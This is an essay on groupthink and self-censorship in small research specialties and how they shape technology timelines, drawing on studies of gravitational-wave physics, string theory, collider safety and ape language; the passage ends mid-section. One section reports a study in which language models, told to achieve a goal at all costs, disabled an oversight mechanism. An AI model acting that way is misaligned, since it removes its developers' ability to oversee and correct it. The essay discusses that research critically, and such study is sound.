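# Groupthink in small research communities and the suppression of doubts about timelines

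## Small research communities and forecasts of when a technology will arrive

A few dozen to a few hundred people do most of the research on any one hard scientific problem. They review one another's papers, meet at the same conferences and often draw on the same funders. Critics say this closeness lets members agree too easily, especially about when a technology they are working towards will arrive. They usually call this groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for when a cohesive group's search for agreement overrides its realistic appraisal of alternatives. In artificial intelligence (AI), the dispute goes back to the 1960s and revived after 2015. Both people who expected AI sooner and people who expected it later have complained that colleagues silenced them.

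Agreement alone does not establish groupthink, because members who each examined the evidence and got it right would also agree. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing how small research groups ordinarily treat dissent and what a forecast of a technology's arrival commits a person to.

### Research specialties, invisible colleges and core sets

A research specialty is the set of people who work on one problem, read and review one another's work, and meet. In the early 1960s Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, revived the old phrase "invisible college" for the informal networks inside such fields. The sociologist Diana Crane (1989) recalls in *How Scientists Communicate* that Price gathered a handful of researchers in his office to study these networks, and that they began by asking whether scientists working on the same problem formed social groups or read each other's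 work without any personal contact.

Crane studied 102 authors in mathematics and 221 in rural sociology, according to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, and in 1972 she defined an invisible college as the network through which some of the researchers in an area keep in touch. In an earlier test, she found that scientists named contacts from outside their area as often as contacts within it, so these networks were not closed. But a tie to even one of the area's most productive scientists was enough to bring a less productive colleague into a large network of influence. If opinions about when a technology will arrive spread the way other opinions do, the views of a few prolific scientists could reach most of a specialty through one or two contacts.

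That last inference goes beyond what Crane measured. She calls her general model "highly speculative" and says the data available at the time were very limited, though she thinks later studies mostly supported it. The glossary also records a criticism more relevant here, that the invisible-college literature barely covers how a group enforces its norms. A map of who talks to whom does not show whether anyone is penalized for disagreeing.

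Even fewer people can judge a disputed result. Sociologists call them the core set, roughly those doing experiments or theory on the point in dispute. The term comes from Harry Collins's long study of physicists searching for gravitational waves (ripples in spacetime). In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2018) explains why outsiders cannot easily check such a result. Running a detector takes skill that nobody can write down completely, and the only reliable sign that someone ran it properly is that it gave the right answer. That sign is useless when the right answer is in dispute, a problem Collins calls the experimenter's regress. The physicist Joseph Weber made early claims to have detected the waves. On Collins's account, other people's negative results were not enough to end those claims, and certain scientists also had to work at getting everyone to agree on which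 experiments were competent.

Core sets also decide quickly what to ignore. For *Rejecting knowledge claims*, Collins emailed a dozen gravitational-wave scientists a paper arguing that the current detectors could never work. Of the ten who replied, none had heard of the paper or intended to study it further, and only two would ask anyone else's opinion of it. A physicist from the field had called it professionally done, so a lay reader would have had little chance of seeing what was wrong. One respondent explained that he had about 800 papers waiting in a folder, many of them good. The survey was small and covered a single paper, from a journal with a special concern for work that orthodoxy rejects, and it is weak evidence of hostility. It does suggest that scientists ordinarily neglect outlying claims, and that a shortage of time is enough to explain this without a conspiracy.

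### Organised skepticism and shared commitment

Robert Merton, a founder of the sociology of science, counted "organised skepticism" among the defining norms of science, meaning that the community as a whole tests every claim, whoever makes it. *Suppression and dissent in science* (Delborne, 2016) gives peer review as the standard example, since editors ask reviewers to look for unsupported inferences and poor methods. In Merton's view, a specialty that punishes doubt is violating the norms of science.

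Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, thought that productive research needs most scientists to work inside a paradigm, a shared set of assumptions, ideas and methods that they do not routinely question. If they kept reopening the foundations, nobody would do the detailed work that eventually shows where the foundations fail. Kuhn also thought that a science without occasional revolutions would stagnate, and he called the pull between commitment and revolution the essential tension. His account fits a pattern that Martin (2014) describes in *Dissent in science*, in which scientists accept questions asked within a field's standard assumptions far more readily than questions about the assumptions themselves. Martin adds a less flattering reason: researchers have built their own work on those assumptions and have a stake in them.

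Scholars still argue over whether Merton's norms describe what scientists do or only what they admire. Delborne partly reconciles the two views by arguing that dissent is easier at the frontier of a field, where even the best scientists do not know the answer and lose little by discarding a provisional idea. Dissent is harder and meets more resistance where a community has built institutions on an idea.

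Forecasts of when a technology will arrive don't fit this scheme well. They rest on frontier evidence, which is thin and open to several readings, yet laboratories and funders may have organised themselves around a date long before anyone can know whether it is right. Kuhn's defence of commitment gives a group good reason to share a method and stick with it through setbacks, but hardly any reason to share a date, since people can build the same machine for twenty years while disagreeing about when it will work.

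### What a timeline is

A timeline is a forecast of when a technology will arrive. It is better to give probabilities for a range of dates and define what counts as arrival, because a single year hides how unsure the forecaster is. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of arrival. People call a timeline short if it puts arrival early and long if it puts arrival late, but these words mean little without specific years.

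Suppose that at the start of 2030 two engineers, Ines and Tom, forecast when the first commercial fusion power plant will open. All the numbers are invented.

| Plant opens by the end of | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| 2034 | 2% | 20% |
| 2039 | 12% | 32% |
| 2049 | 50% | 50% |
| 2069 | 90% | 65% |
| Later than 2069, or never | 10% | 35% |

Tom and Ines both have a median at the end of 2049, but Tom thinks a plant within five years is ten times as likely as Ines does. Someone who asked them only for "the year" would miss this difference. Suppose a grid operator can spend $1 million now on preparations that will save $10 million if a plant opens by the end of 2034, and nothing otherwise. The spending pays off on average if the chance of that is above 10%. Tom should recommend it and Ines should advise against it, even though both have done the arithmetic correctly.

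The example also shows how a forecaster can wrongly appear to lose their nerve. If no plant has opened by the end of 2034, Ines and Tom should both rule out 2030–2034 and rescale their remaining probabilities. Ines's median barely moves, to the middle of 2050, while Tom's moves to about 2063 (by linear interpolation between the dates in the table). An observer might accuse Tom of giving in to his colleagues, or of pushing back the date every time it comes near, even though he has only followed his original forecast.

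### Why dates are open to social influence

Most scientific opinions are open to some social influence, but timelines seem unusually exposed, partly because correction comes so late. Suppose someone initially finds Ines and Tom equally credible, and five years pass without a plant. Ines gave this a 98% chance and Tom 80%, so that person should now favour Ines by only about 55% to 45%. Five years is long enough for a doctorate or a couple of grants, yet it has provided almost no evidence about who was right. An early arrival would be much stronger evidence, since a plant in 2033 would shift the odds towards Tom by a factor of ten. Until something like that happens, a forecaster gets far more feedback from colleagues than from events.

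People fund research on the strength of forecast dates. *Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) describes a British government white paper on genetics that committed £10 million over three years to reviving gene therapy research and suggested that clinical licences might follow within five to ten years. Months earlier, researchers had suspended trials after two patients in a French study developed leukaemia. A proposal that offered licences in thirty years, or at some unknown time, would have been harder to fund. Careers also depend on these dates. A student choosing a specialty is betting that its problem will be neither solved nor abandoned before they have made a name in it, and a researcher fifteen years in has a lot to lose by concluding that the bet was bad.

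The sociology of expectations studies how such promises affect the people who hear them. Its central claim, made by the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente in *Promising technology* (1993), is that promises turn into requirements. A group's promise that a technology is coming attracts money and the attention of rivals, who each take the others' efforts as evidence that the technology is real. Eventually a firm or a government feels that it has to take part, and the original hope becomes an obligation to deliver. Van Lente traced versions of this in the rise of membrane technology, the worldwide race for high-definition television, and a research project at the chemical company AKZO, where expectations set the agenda and protected the project.

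Scholars in this tradition call expectations "performative". Nerlich (2017) explains that a picture of the future leads people to act now, for instance by investing, and that these actions help bring that future about. A published timeline may therefore be a sincere estimate, a way of raising money, or both, and the wording will not usually show which. An optimistic date can even become less wrong if it attracts people who do the work.

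Brown, following van Lente, describes a field in which advocates have to restate the promise more firmly as doubts grow, until the effort becomes too great and expectations collapse all at once. His main case is xenotransplantation, or transplanting animal organs into people. A member of the British body that oversaw the field remembered that in the 1990s it had seemed "just around the corner", with one kind of organ rejection left to overcome. But results in animals stayed poor. The drug company Novartis then withdrew its funding from the leading British firm almost overnight, just as reports leaked that negative findings had been concealed.

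This is decent evidence that promises can exceed results and that doubt can become harder to admit as it grows stronger. It is weaker evidence about dates in general. Brown's witnesses were looking back on a failure, and one of them says outright that he is being wise after the event. Brown also says that new fields need extravagant promises to win investment, whether or not they later succeed, so an incentive to name an early date does not make the date wrong.

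### Who is most certain

MacKenzie (1998) argues in *The Certainty Trough* that confidence in a technology does not rise steadily with knowledge of it. His best-known case is the guidance of ballistic missiles. The people who produced the knowledge about missile accuracy knew how many assumptions had gone into it, and they were fairly uncertain. The least uncertain were people who relied on that knowledge and were committed to the missile programme but had not produced the knowledge themselves. Doubt was highest among those alienated from the technology or attached to a rival, such as Barry Goldwater, the 1964 presidential candidate, who favoured bombers and attacked the missiles' accuracy as untested. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the trough is the dip at the committed users, between the moderate uncertainty of the producers and the high uncertainty of the opponents.

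Brown reports something similar in biotechnology, where most of the uncertainties present in the laboratory are lost by the time a claim reaches press releases and policy papers. If the same happens with timelines, funders, managers and enthusiasts close to a specialty will tend to be more confident about dates than the researchers are, and the field's apparent view will depend a lot on who is asked.

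There are reasons to use the trough cautiously. MacKenzie presents it as a schematic pattern that several pieces of research suggest, not as a measured curve. Its horizontal axis combines distance from the work with attitude towards it, but a person can be far away and indifferent. MacKenzie's missile case also concerns how well a technology works, whereas a timeline concerns when it will work. Finally, the trough separates producers from users, although the same people can be both. A scientist may be quite unsure at the bench but fairly certain in a grant application, and Brown stresses that research communities write their own press releases, using the language of breakthrough for results they carefully qualified in the journal article.

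A skeptic about a timeline doubts the date that prevails in the specialty, and may expect the technology later or sooner. Skeptics of xenotransplantation in the 1990s thought it was further off than the enthusiasts did, and they were right. Many scientists said that the giant gravitational-wave detectors would never work, but the detectors picked up a signal in September 2015. A skeptic can also doubt in both directions at once. If everyone else in a specialty shared Ines's forecast, Tom would seem reckless to colleagues who asked him about 2034 and pessimistic to those who asked about 2069.

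## Groupthink: the theory, the evidence and its use for scientific fields

Janis introduced the term "groupthink" in 1971 to explain why small groups of senior officials had made some terrible decisions. He proposed a chain of causes, and other researchers have since tested several of its links, with mixed results. People who accuse a specialty of groupthink usually mean something less specific, that its members agree too readily.

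### Janis's theory

The chain starts with cohesion, roughly how strongly members are attached to one another and to the group. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) points out that Janis considered cohesion necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. Structural faults make groupthink more likely: the group is insulated from outsiders, its leader pushes a favoured answer, it has no methodical way of weighing options, and its members share a background and an ideology. Stress also makes it more likely, as when members face an outside threat and see little hope of improving on the leader's solution, or when a recent failure has shaken their confidence.

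Janis argued that under these conditions members begin to seek agreement for its own sake. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) lists the eight resulting symptoms, grouped into Janis's three types.

| Type | Symptoms |
|---|---|
| Overestimating the group | Illusion of invulnerability; belief in the group's inherent morality |
| Closed-mindedness | Collective rationalisation of warnings; stereotypes of outsiders |
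| Pressure towards uniformity | Self-censorship; illusion of unanimity; direct pressure on dissenters; self-appointed "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information away |

Janis expected such a group to decide badly in seven ways. Its members consider too few alternatives and too few objectives, ignore the risks of the option they prefer, never reconsider options they rejected, search poorly for information, selectively read what they find, and make no contingency plan.

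Janis based the theory partly on the Bay of Pigs invasion. In April 1961 President John F. Kennedy and his advisers let the CIA land about 1,400 Cuban exiles in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. On Janis's account, the advisers, fresh from an election victory, felt that they could not fail and dismissed Castro's army as too weak to matter. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House aide, opposed the plan in memos but said little in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took him aside and told him not to push any further because the president had made up his mind. In Janis's terms, this made Robert Kennedy a mindguard. The advisers also assumed that the exiles could escape to the mountains if the landing failed, although miles of swamp lay in between.

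Later scholars have read the same events differently. Rose cites a 1998 study of declassified documents in which Roderick Kramer found political calculation and not necessarily groupthink. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of the research, reports that the psychologist Clark McCauley classed the Bay of Pigs as compliance, in which people agree in public without being persuaded. Janis mostly had internalisation in mind, in which people come to believe what the group believes. This difference matters a lot for disputes over timelines. An anonymous survey would expose compliance, because members would give different dates in private, but it would not detect internalisation, because members would sincerely give the shared date.

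### Evidence from historical decisions

Esser considers a 1992 study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues the most rigorous work on historical cases. They examined ten decisions, seven Janis had analysed and three he had suggested as candidates. For each decision, they used historians' accounts to sort a standard set of statements about group behaviour by how well each described the group, and compared the result with profiles of an ideal groupthink case and an ideally careful group. The results agreed with all seven of Janis's classifications. Of the three new cases, Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany looked like groupthink, while two American rescue missions did not.

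Tetlock's group also tested the causal chain statistically. Structural and procedural faults were strongly linked to agreement-seeking, which was strongly linked to the symptoms and, through them, to defective decisions. Cohesion and stress were only weakly linked to agreement-seeking. The study therefore supported Janis's sorting of the cases but undermined his view that cohesion was the most important condition. The support for his sorting is also weaker than it looks, because the historians knew how each decision had turned out, and historians explaining a fiasco tend to describe a dysfunctional group.

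McCauley's reanalysis supports the same conclusion. He counted how many of eight antecedents of groupthink were present in each of eight decisions. Pearl Harbor had three, and he classed it as groupthink. The decision to blockade Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis, the standard example of a group avoiding groupthink, had five. Days earlier the same advisers had quickly agreed that some tough military response was necessary, which McCauley did class as groupthink. All eight groups were cohesive, so cohesion could not distinguish the good decisions from the bad. Insulation, a leader who promoted a favoured option, and similarity among members distinguished them best.

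The space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after its launch in January 1986, has attracted more groupthink analyses than most other cases. Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer coded the 88 statements in the presidential commission's report that related to an element of the theory. About two thirds indicated that the element was present. The proportion rose during the 24 hours before launch and then stayed high.

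This evidence is limited because the commission was writing about a disaster, so its report would naturally dwell on what went wrong, and nobody coded the paperwork of a successful launch for comparison. The case also fits Janis's theory poorly in one important respect. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets argued openly against launching in the cold, and managers overruled them. In a typical groupthink case, people don't voice their dissent. Rose lists one later analyst, Mark Maier, who concluded that Challenger was not groupthink because two of the symptoms were missing.

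Esser's review ends with ten confirmed cases of groupthink and five of careful decision-making. These counts don't show how common groupthink is, because researchers mostly looked for it in decisions that had already failed. A study of 19 international crises by Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth partly avoids this problem because it included both good and bad outcomes. The more procedural defects they found in a decision, the worse it turned out for the United States. But this tests only the last step in the theory, that sloppy decision-making leads to bad outcomes, which people would expect even without the theory.

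### Evidence from experiments

Experimenters can vary the supposed causes of groupthink directly. In a typical experiment, according to Rose, three to six people, often students, spend 20 to 40 minutes on a decision task. To create cohesion, experimenters have put friends together, told strangers that their personalities match, or offered a prize to the best group.

Esser reviewed eleven such studies and found that cohesion had weak effects or none, and that some effects were the opposite of what the theory predicts. In a 1985 experiment by Carrie Leana, members of the less cohesive groups withheld more of what they knew, and two later studies also found less self-censorship in cohesive groups. Perhaps people find it easier to contradict a friend than a stranger. A pooled analysis of nine experiments found no overall relation between cohesion and the quality of decisions, although cohesion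 may have done some harm in large groups when it was based on members liking one another.

Leadership had much clearer effects. Groups whose leaders announced a preferred solution early discussed fewer options and tended to adopt the leader's. In Leana's study, members of these groups were also less likely to agree with the solution in private, which suggests that they were going along with the leader rather than being persuaded.

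Few experiments have reproduced the bad decisions that groupthink theory is meant to explain. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, found that studies of cohesion and leadership style showed no harm to performance, and that no research had supported the theory's full causal sequence. In 2000, Won-Woo Park tried to test the whole model at once with 64 teams of four students. By Aldag's count, two of Park's 23 predicted relationships matched the theory, and seven were statistically significant in the opposite direction.

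Students who spend less than an hour in a group with nothing at stake are a poor substitute for presidential advisers, or for researchers who will review one another's papers for thirty years. The null results are therefore weaker evidence against Janis than null results from realistic groups would be. But they leave his defenders relying on the case studies, which have the hindsight problems described above.

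### Do the symptoms belong together?

In 1980 Jeanne Longley and Dean Pruitt objected that Janis's symptoms were just a list of things that happened to occur together in a handful of cases, with no theory of why they should. Later measurements give this some support. If the eight symptoms were distinct parts of one syndrome, people should answer different questions about the same symptom consistently. On one commercial questionnaire, the individual symptoms scored between 0.02 and 0.46 on the usual measure of consistency, where 1 is perfect and researchers generally want about 0.7. Esser notes that the questionnaire may be at fault, since it asks people to report on their colleagues' private thoughts.

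Robert Baron argued in 2005 that the symptoms of groupthink are real but turn up nearly everywhere, including in ordinary groups that are neither under great stress nor especially cohesive. His explanation was that people routinely conform to groups they identify with and become more extreme when they talk to people who agree with them. If Baron is right, an observer can learn very little from finding self-censorship in a specialty, because almost any committee would show some.

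Researchers also disagree about what counts as groupthink, which makes things worse. Janis insisted that an analyst should find practically all the symptoms, along with the antecedents and the defects, before calling something groupthink, but others accept only a few. Aldag finds at least four meanings in use. Under the loosest, groupthink is whatever a group did before things went badly, so every failure confirms the theory.

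The evidence supports a more modest claim than the theory makes, but a useful one. Groups consider fewer options when a leader states a preference early, and probably also when members are insulated from outsiders and have no procedure that makes them consider alternatives. Some members then go along without being convinced. A critic who suspects this in a specialty would do well to ask whether prominent researchers announce their timelines before others have formed their own, and whether anyone has to take rival forecasts seriously. Friendship among researchers, a common complaint, is weak evidence of groupthink by itself.

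### A model of collective denial

None of this explains how a whole group could sincerely believe something that its members have good evidence against. The economist Roland Bénabou offers an explanation that needs no bullying and no bad reasoning about other people's opinions. In Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013), members of a joint project all receive the same news about its prospects, and each decides whether to face it. The final payoff to member $i$ is

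$$U_i = \theta\,[\alpha e_i + (1-\alpha)\,\bar e_{-i}]$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 if the member keeps working on the project and 0 if they stop, and $\bar e_{-i}$ is the share of the other members who keep working. The project's value, $\theta$, is $\theta_H$ after good news and $\theta_L$ after bad news. The weight $1-\alpha$ measures how much each member's payoff depends on the others. Working reduces a member's payoff by $c$. While they wait for the outcome, members also enjoy or dread what they expect, and this feeling is worth $s$ times their expected payoff. Someone with $s=0$ has no reason to fool themselves. For anyone else, denying bad news makes the wait more pleasant but means continuing with a bad project.

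Bénabou's main result is that denial spreads when $\theta_L$ is negative, so that carrying on after bad news does damage. Colleagues who carry on then make the truth more painful for everyone else, which makes looking away more attractive. When $\theta_L$ is positive, colleagues' misplaced optimism does some good, the truth becomes easier to bear, and denial limits itself. He calls this benign case group morale. If people's fates are closely enough tied, the same group can settle into either shared realism or shared denial. For some range of $s$ both are stable when

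$$(1-q)(\theta_H-\theta_L) < (1-\alpha)(-\theta_L)$$

where $q$ is the probability, before any news, that the news will be good.

In an example with invented numbers, five researchers in a laboratory share gains and losses equally, so $\alpha = 0.2$. If the project is sound and everyone works on it, each gains 10. If it is unsound and everyone persists, each loses 20, in reputation and wasted years. Stopping yields 0, and working reduces a member's payoff by 1. At the outset the project has a 90% chance of being sound, $s$ is 0.4, later payoffs count in full, and self-deception carries no penalty of its own. The condition holds because 0.1 × 30 = 3 is less than 0.8 × 20 = 16. Then bad news arrives, and one member, Mara, has to decide how to interpret it.

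| | Colleagues accept the news | Colleagues deny the news |
|---|---|---|
| Mara accepts it | 0 | −22.4 |
| Mara denies it | −1 | −18.2 |

If Mara's colleagues accept the news, everyone stops and she gets 0 by joining them. Denying it would leave her at −1, because she would lose 4 and spend 1 in effort, and gain only 4 from pleasant anticipation. If the other four persist, she will lose at least 16 whatever she does. Facing the facts also means dreading the loss while she waits, which takes away another 6.4 and leaves her at −22.4. Denial raises her eventual loss to 20 and takes 1 in effort, but she spends the wait mostly hopeful, which adds 2.8 and leaves her at −18.2. (A habitual denier knows that her optimism may be self-serving, so she falls back on the original 90%. Someone who normally faces facts would trust her own optimism completely, so the gain from anticipation is larger in the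 left-hand column.) In this lab, Mara does best by thinking as her colleagues do. Collective denial is therefore stable, even though it leaves each of them 18.2 worse off than collective realism.

The example also suggests why such a group treats dissenters badly. Before any news arrives, all five would want a rule protecting anyone who brings bad news, but once they are in denial they would all prefer that person to keep quiet. Bénabou also shows that subordinates in a hierarchy tend to adopt their leaders' realism or denial, because leaders' mistakes harm subordinates more than subordinates' mistakes harm leaders. This fits the experimental finding that leadership matters, though the mechanism is different.

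Bénabou concedes that nobody had formally studied motivated belief at the level of a whole firm or market. His best evidence for the model comes from the American housing bubble of the 2000s. Mid-level managers in the mortgage securities business were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. They would probably not have done this if they were only pretending to believe that prices would rise.

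Unlike the members of Mara's lab, members of a specialty can often move to another problem, and Bénabou expects denial mainly where people have few ways out. They also don't necessarily suffer from one another's optimism. Van Lente found that bold promises can bring a whole field money. As long as they do, a researcher gains from colleagues' overconfidence, and Bénabou's model predicts no contagion. The prediction changes if overpromising threatens a funding collapse that would hurt everyone. A critic who wants to apply the model to a field's timelines therefore has to show that members would share a large loss and that their colleagues' persistence would make it larger.

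### Can a whole specialty have groupthink?

Janis studied small groups that had to make a decision. The researchers in a specialty don't meet as one group and rarely make decisions together. Philosophers of science have argued since 2006 about whether his theory applies to specialties at all.

Miriam Solomon started the argument with *Groupthink versus the Wisdom of Crowds* (2006), a critique of the common belief that scientists get closer to the truth by reasoning together. Her case runs roughly as follows:

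1. Groups that talk their way to a consensus put pressure on their members to agree.
2. Under that pressure, some members withhold evidence or doubts.
3. Dissenting positions often rest on particular data or insights, which the group loses when the dissenter gives way.
4. Scientists who deliberate are subject to the same pressures as anyone else.
5. Deliberation can therefore make a science less successful, and scientists would sometimes do better to combine independent judgments or to let the disagreement stand.

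The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives two reasons to accept the second premise. People may keep quiet because they fear disapproval, or because what others have already said makes them doubt their own information. Such doubt can arise even in a friendly group. The mixed record of groupthink research weakens Solomon's argument most at the first premise. She relied largely on evidence from business, and experiments suggest that the pressure depends heavily on who leads the discussion and how.

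Tollefsen (2006), in *Group Deliberation, Social Cohesion, and Scientific Teamwork*, accepts that groups can suppress dissent but rejects the general pessimism. She looks at small research teams, whose members act jointly on a shared task, and argues from research on group dynamics that they can reduce the danger. She concludes only that there is reason for cautious optimism in certain scientific contexts. This restricts Solomon's fifth step more than it refutes it, since a team that takes no precautions could still go wrong as Solomon describes.

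K. Brad Wray raises a more basic objection. In *Collaborative Research, Deliberation, and Innovation* (2014), he argues that the consensus of a specialty does not result from deliberation. Physicists, for example, decide separately which papers to build on, and eventually most of them are building on the same ones. If he is right, the fourth premise is true but irrelevant. Wray does think that research teams can learn from Janis. He considers them at risk of groupthink when they need to generate alternatives, and he recommends letting people work alone at that stage. When a team is evaluating proposals it already has, he thinks groupthink is less likely and discussion can help.

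Wray seems right that a specialty as a whole is not the kind of group that can have groupthink in Janis's sense. This is only partly reassuring, because members of a specialty can still copy one another or follow the funding without meeting. Specialties also contain many small groups that do meet and make decisions, such as hiring committees, grant panels and the teams that write official assessments. An accusation of groupthink is much easier to test if the accuser names one of these groups.

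### String theory

String theorists hope to unite gravity with quantum mechanics by proposing that the basic constituents of matter are tiny vibrating strings. In *The Trouble with Physics* (2006), the physicist Lee Smolin complained that they had come to dominate fundamental theory without experimental support. Citing Janis on groupthink, he described their community as extremely self-confident, unusually uniform in its views, uninterested in the ideas of outside experts and inclined to read the evidence optimistically.

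The string theorist Joseph Polchinski disputed Smolin's account of the physics in a 2007 review. He defended string theory by pointing to its results, including a mathematical correspondence between theories of gravity and theories of the kind that describe quarks. If many physicists had independently concluded that string theory was the most productive subject to work on, the field would have looked much as Smolin described it. String theorists also didn't agree on everything. In the same years, two leading figures, Leonard Susskind and David Gross, disagreed in public about whether the theory's enormous number of possible universes was an insight or a failure.

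Smolin's evidence is largely what he saw and heard, and he had worked on a rival approach. MacKenzie's certainty trough predicts strong doubt among people attached to a rival, whether or not the doubt is justified. Esser also warns that most of Janis's symptoms are private beliefs or acts, which outsiders cannot observe reliably. Smolin did have some inside knowledge of the field, having published on string theory himself. But he had no comparison group, and physicists in other successful specialties may well be just as confident and uninterested in outsiders.

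Wray's objection applies fully to string theory, because no meeting ever decided that theorists should work on it. Smolin's complaint about jobs is harder to dismiss. Hiring committees are small groups that do deliberate, and if they passed over good candidates for working on other approaches, the field would have narrowed without anyone changing their mind. Showing this would require records of who applied and who was hired, which neither side produced.

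### Physicists and the safety of their own collider

The second case does involve small groups with a question to answer. In 1999 the director of Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York asked four physicists whether the laboratory's new collider could cause a catastrophe, for example by creating a form of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. They thought the risk was negligible. In 2008 a group of five, most of them at the European laboratory CERN, reached the same conclusion about the much more powerful Large Hadron Collider.

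On paper, several of Janis's conditions were present. The assessors shared training and an outlook, and their colleagues had spent years and billions building the collider. The legal scholar Eric Johnson argued in 2009 that a court asked to halt the collider, unable to judge the physics, should look at who wrote the safety case and what might have biased them.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) showed in *Probing the Improbable* why the quality of the group matters even when its stated risk is tiny:

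$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{disaster}\mid\text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{disaster}\mid\text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed})$$

"Sound" and "flawed" refer to the safety argument. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the argument puts the risk at one in a billion, that one such argument in a thousand contains a serious flaw, and that the risk given a flaw is one in ten thousand. The second term is then one in ten million, a hundred times the risk the assessors reported. Asking a second team to check the argument helps, but less than it appears to if the second team shares the first one's blind spots.

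The rebuttal is that the physicists responded to criticism with evidence that anyone could examine. They had originally argued that cosmic rays have been producing similar collisions for billions of years and the Earth is still here. Critics objected that a microscopic black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the planet, while one made in a collider might move slowly enough to stay. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered that very dense stars would have stopped even the fast ones, so if such black holes were dangerous, those stars would not have lasted as long as they have. Outside physicists could challenge specific claims in the published analysis, and a committee of scientists reviewed the safety report for CERN.

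This looks like the case Wray considers favourable, a group evaluating a definite proposal, and Tollefsen's optimism seems justified too. The collider has since run without incident, but this is hardly any evidence that the assessment was sound, because a very unlikely disaster would almost always fail to occur even if the reasoning about it was bad. The assessors' stake in the answer was a good reason to demand outside review, but not to think them wrong.

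### Ape language and AI "scheming"

In the 1960s and 1970s several teams of psychologists tried to teach language to apes, and many came to believe they had succeeded. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, retell the story as a warning to people who study AI. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs of American Sign Language in her first few years and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Francine Patterson reported that her gorilla Koko had learned over 1,000 signs. By 1978 researchers in the field expected a breakthrough.

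Herbert Terrace of Columbia University had shared these hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. But when he recorded and analysed Nim's interactions with the trainers, he found that they had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, consisted of repeated demands for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funders abandoned the field.

Summerfield and colleagues blame a cycle of hype, researchers' excessive attachment to their animals and to the prize, reliance on anecdote without controls, and the lack of a theory of what would count as language. They do not list pressure on dissenters. There was even open dissent in Koko's case, since collaborators regularly accused Patterson of reading too much into Koko's signing. Separate teams with separate animals made similar mistakes because they wanted the same result and used the same loose methods.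 Calling this shared error groupthink would hide how it happened. One researcher within the field also corrected it using better records, which again fits Wray's account of how researchers in a specialty change their minds.

Later work with a bonobo called Kanzi was more impressive. Tamisiea (2026), in *Can bonobos use their imagination?*, describes him as able to understand spoken English and reports tests in which he could identify imaginary juice and grapes. Neither ability amounts to producing grammatical sentences, so Terrace's finding about Nim stands. But Summerfield and colleagues go too far when they write that the early excitement came to naught, and funders who withdrew from a whole field over one set of negative results may have overcorrected.

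Summerfield and colleagues draw a comparison with studies of AI "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers or users do not want. In one study, researchers gave language models a goal such as making public transport more efficient and told them to achieve it at all costs. The models then found information suggesting that their developers wanted something else, and some took steps such as disabling an oversight mechanism. Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers have relied too much on striking examples like this, used too few control conditions, and written too much about what models "want" or "know". An obvious control would be to remove the instruction to succeed at all costs and see how much of the behaviour remains.

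Some safety researchers would answer that they are often looking for counterexamples. If a developer claims that a model always behaves well, one clear failure refutes the claim without a control group. This is a good defence of reporting the failure, but a weaker one of calling it scheming, which is a claim about why the model did it. The ape researchers went wrong when they made claims of that kind. But experimenters can run a language model thousands of times under slightly different instructions, which nobody could do with Washoe, so mistakes of interpretation should be quicker to find.

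Summerfield and colleagues accept that scheming is possible in principle and say they want better evidence because they take the risk seriously. They wrote the paper at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which studies these risks. Twelve people inside the field's institutions published a sharp criticism of its methods under their own names, which is hard to reconcile with a strong charge of groupthink. A junior researcher without a government post might still have found such a paper harder to write. The criticism covers studies available by mid-2025 and does not settle how later systems behave.

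## Self-censorship and false impressions of what colleagues believe

Self-censorship, one of Janis's symptoms of groupthink, can mislead insiders as well as outsiders. A researcher who keeps quiet out of fear looks just like one who agrees, so members of a specialty can be wrong about what most of their colleagues believe.

### Why people keep quiet

Self-censorship means withholding a relevant view because one expects to suffer socially or professionally for expressing it. People also keep quiet for other reasons. Suppose a well-known physicist tells a fusion workshop in 2030 that the first commercial plant will open by 2040, asks for objections and gets none. Lena doesn't expect a plant before 2060, but she censors herself because the speaker may review her next grant application. Omar used to say 2060 too, but he decided that the speaker understood reactor design better than he did and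 adopted the speaker's date as his own. This is deference. Priya expects a plant by 2034 because of a technique she won't discuss, since it might also help someone make material for nuclear weapons. Withholding something to prevent harm is discretion. Jun has never thought about dates and has nothing to add. An anonymous survey would probably reveal Lena's and Priya's estimates, but it would miss Omar's earlier doubt.

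Some AI safety researchers have openly withheld results. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) describes how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), historically influential in the field, kept results to itself because it worried they would help developers build more capable systems and attract more investment. Ajeya Cotra, whom McLean interviewed, thought this had gone too far, because work that gets little outside criticism is likely to be worse. Colleagues also cannot assess arguments they never see, so if people who expect a technology early withhold their best reasons for fear of speeding it up, everyone else will hear only the weaker ones.

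### Preference falsification, the spiral of silence and pluralistic ignorance

The economist Timur Kuran calls it "preference falsification" when people misrepresent what they want or think because of perceived social pressure. Lena would be doing this if she told the speaker that she also expected a plant by 2040. Her silence only withholds a doubt from the workshop, but false agreement would also make the forecast appear to have one more supporter. Kuran used the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Many citizens had publicly supported governments they privately opposed, so even the opposition did not know how large it was.

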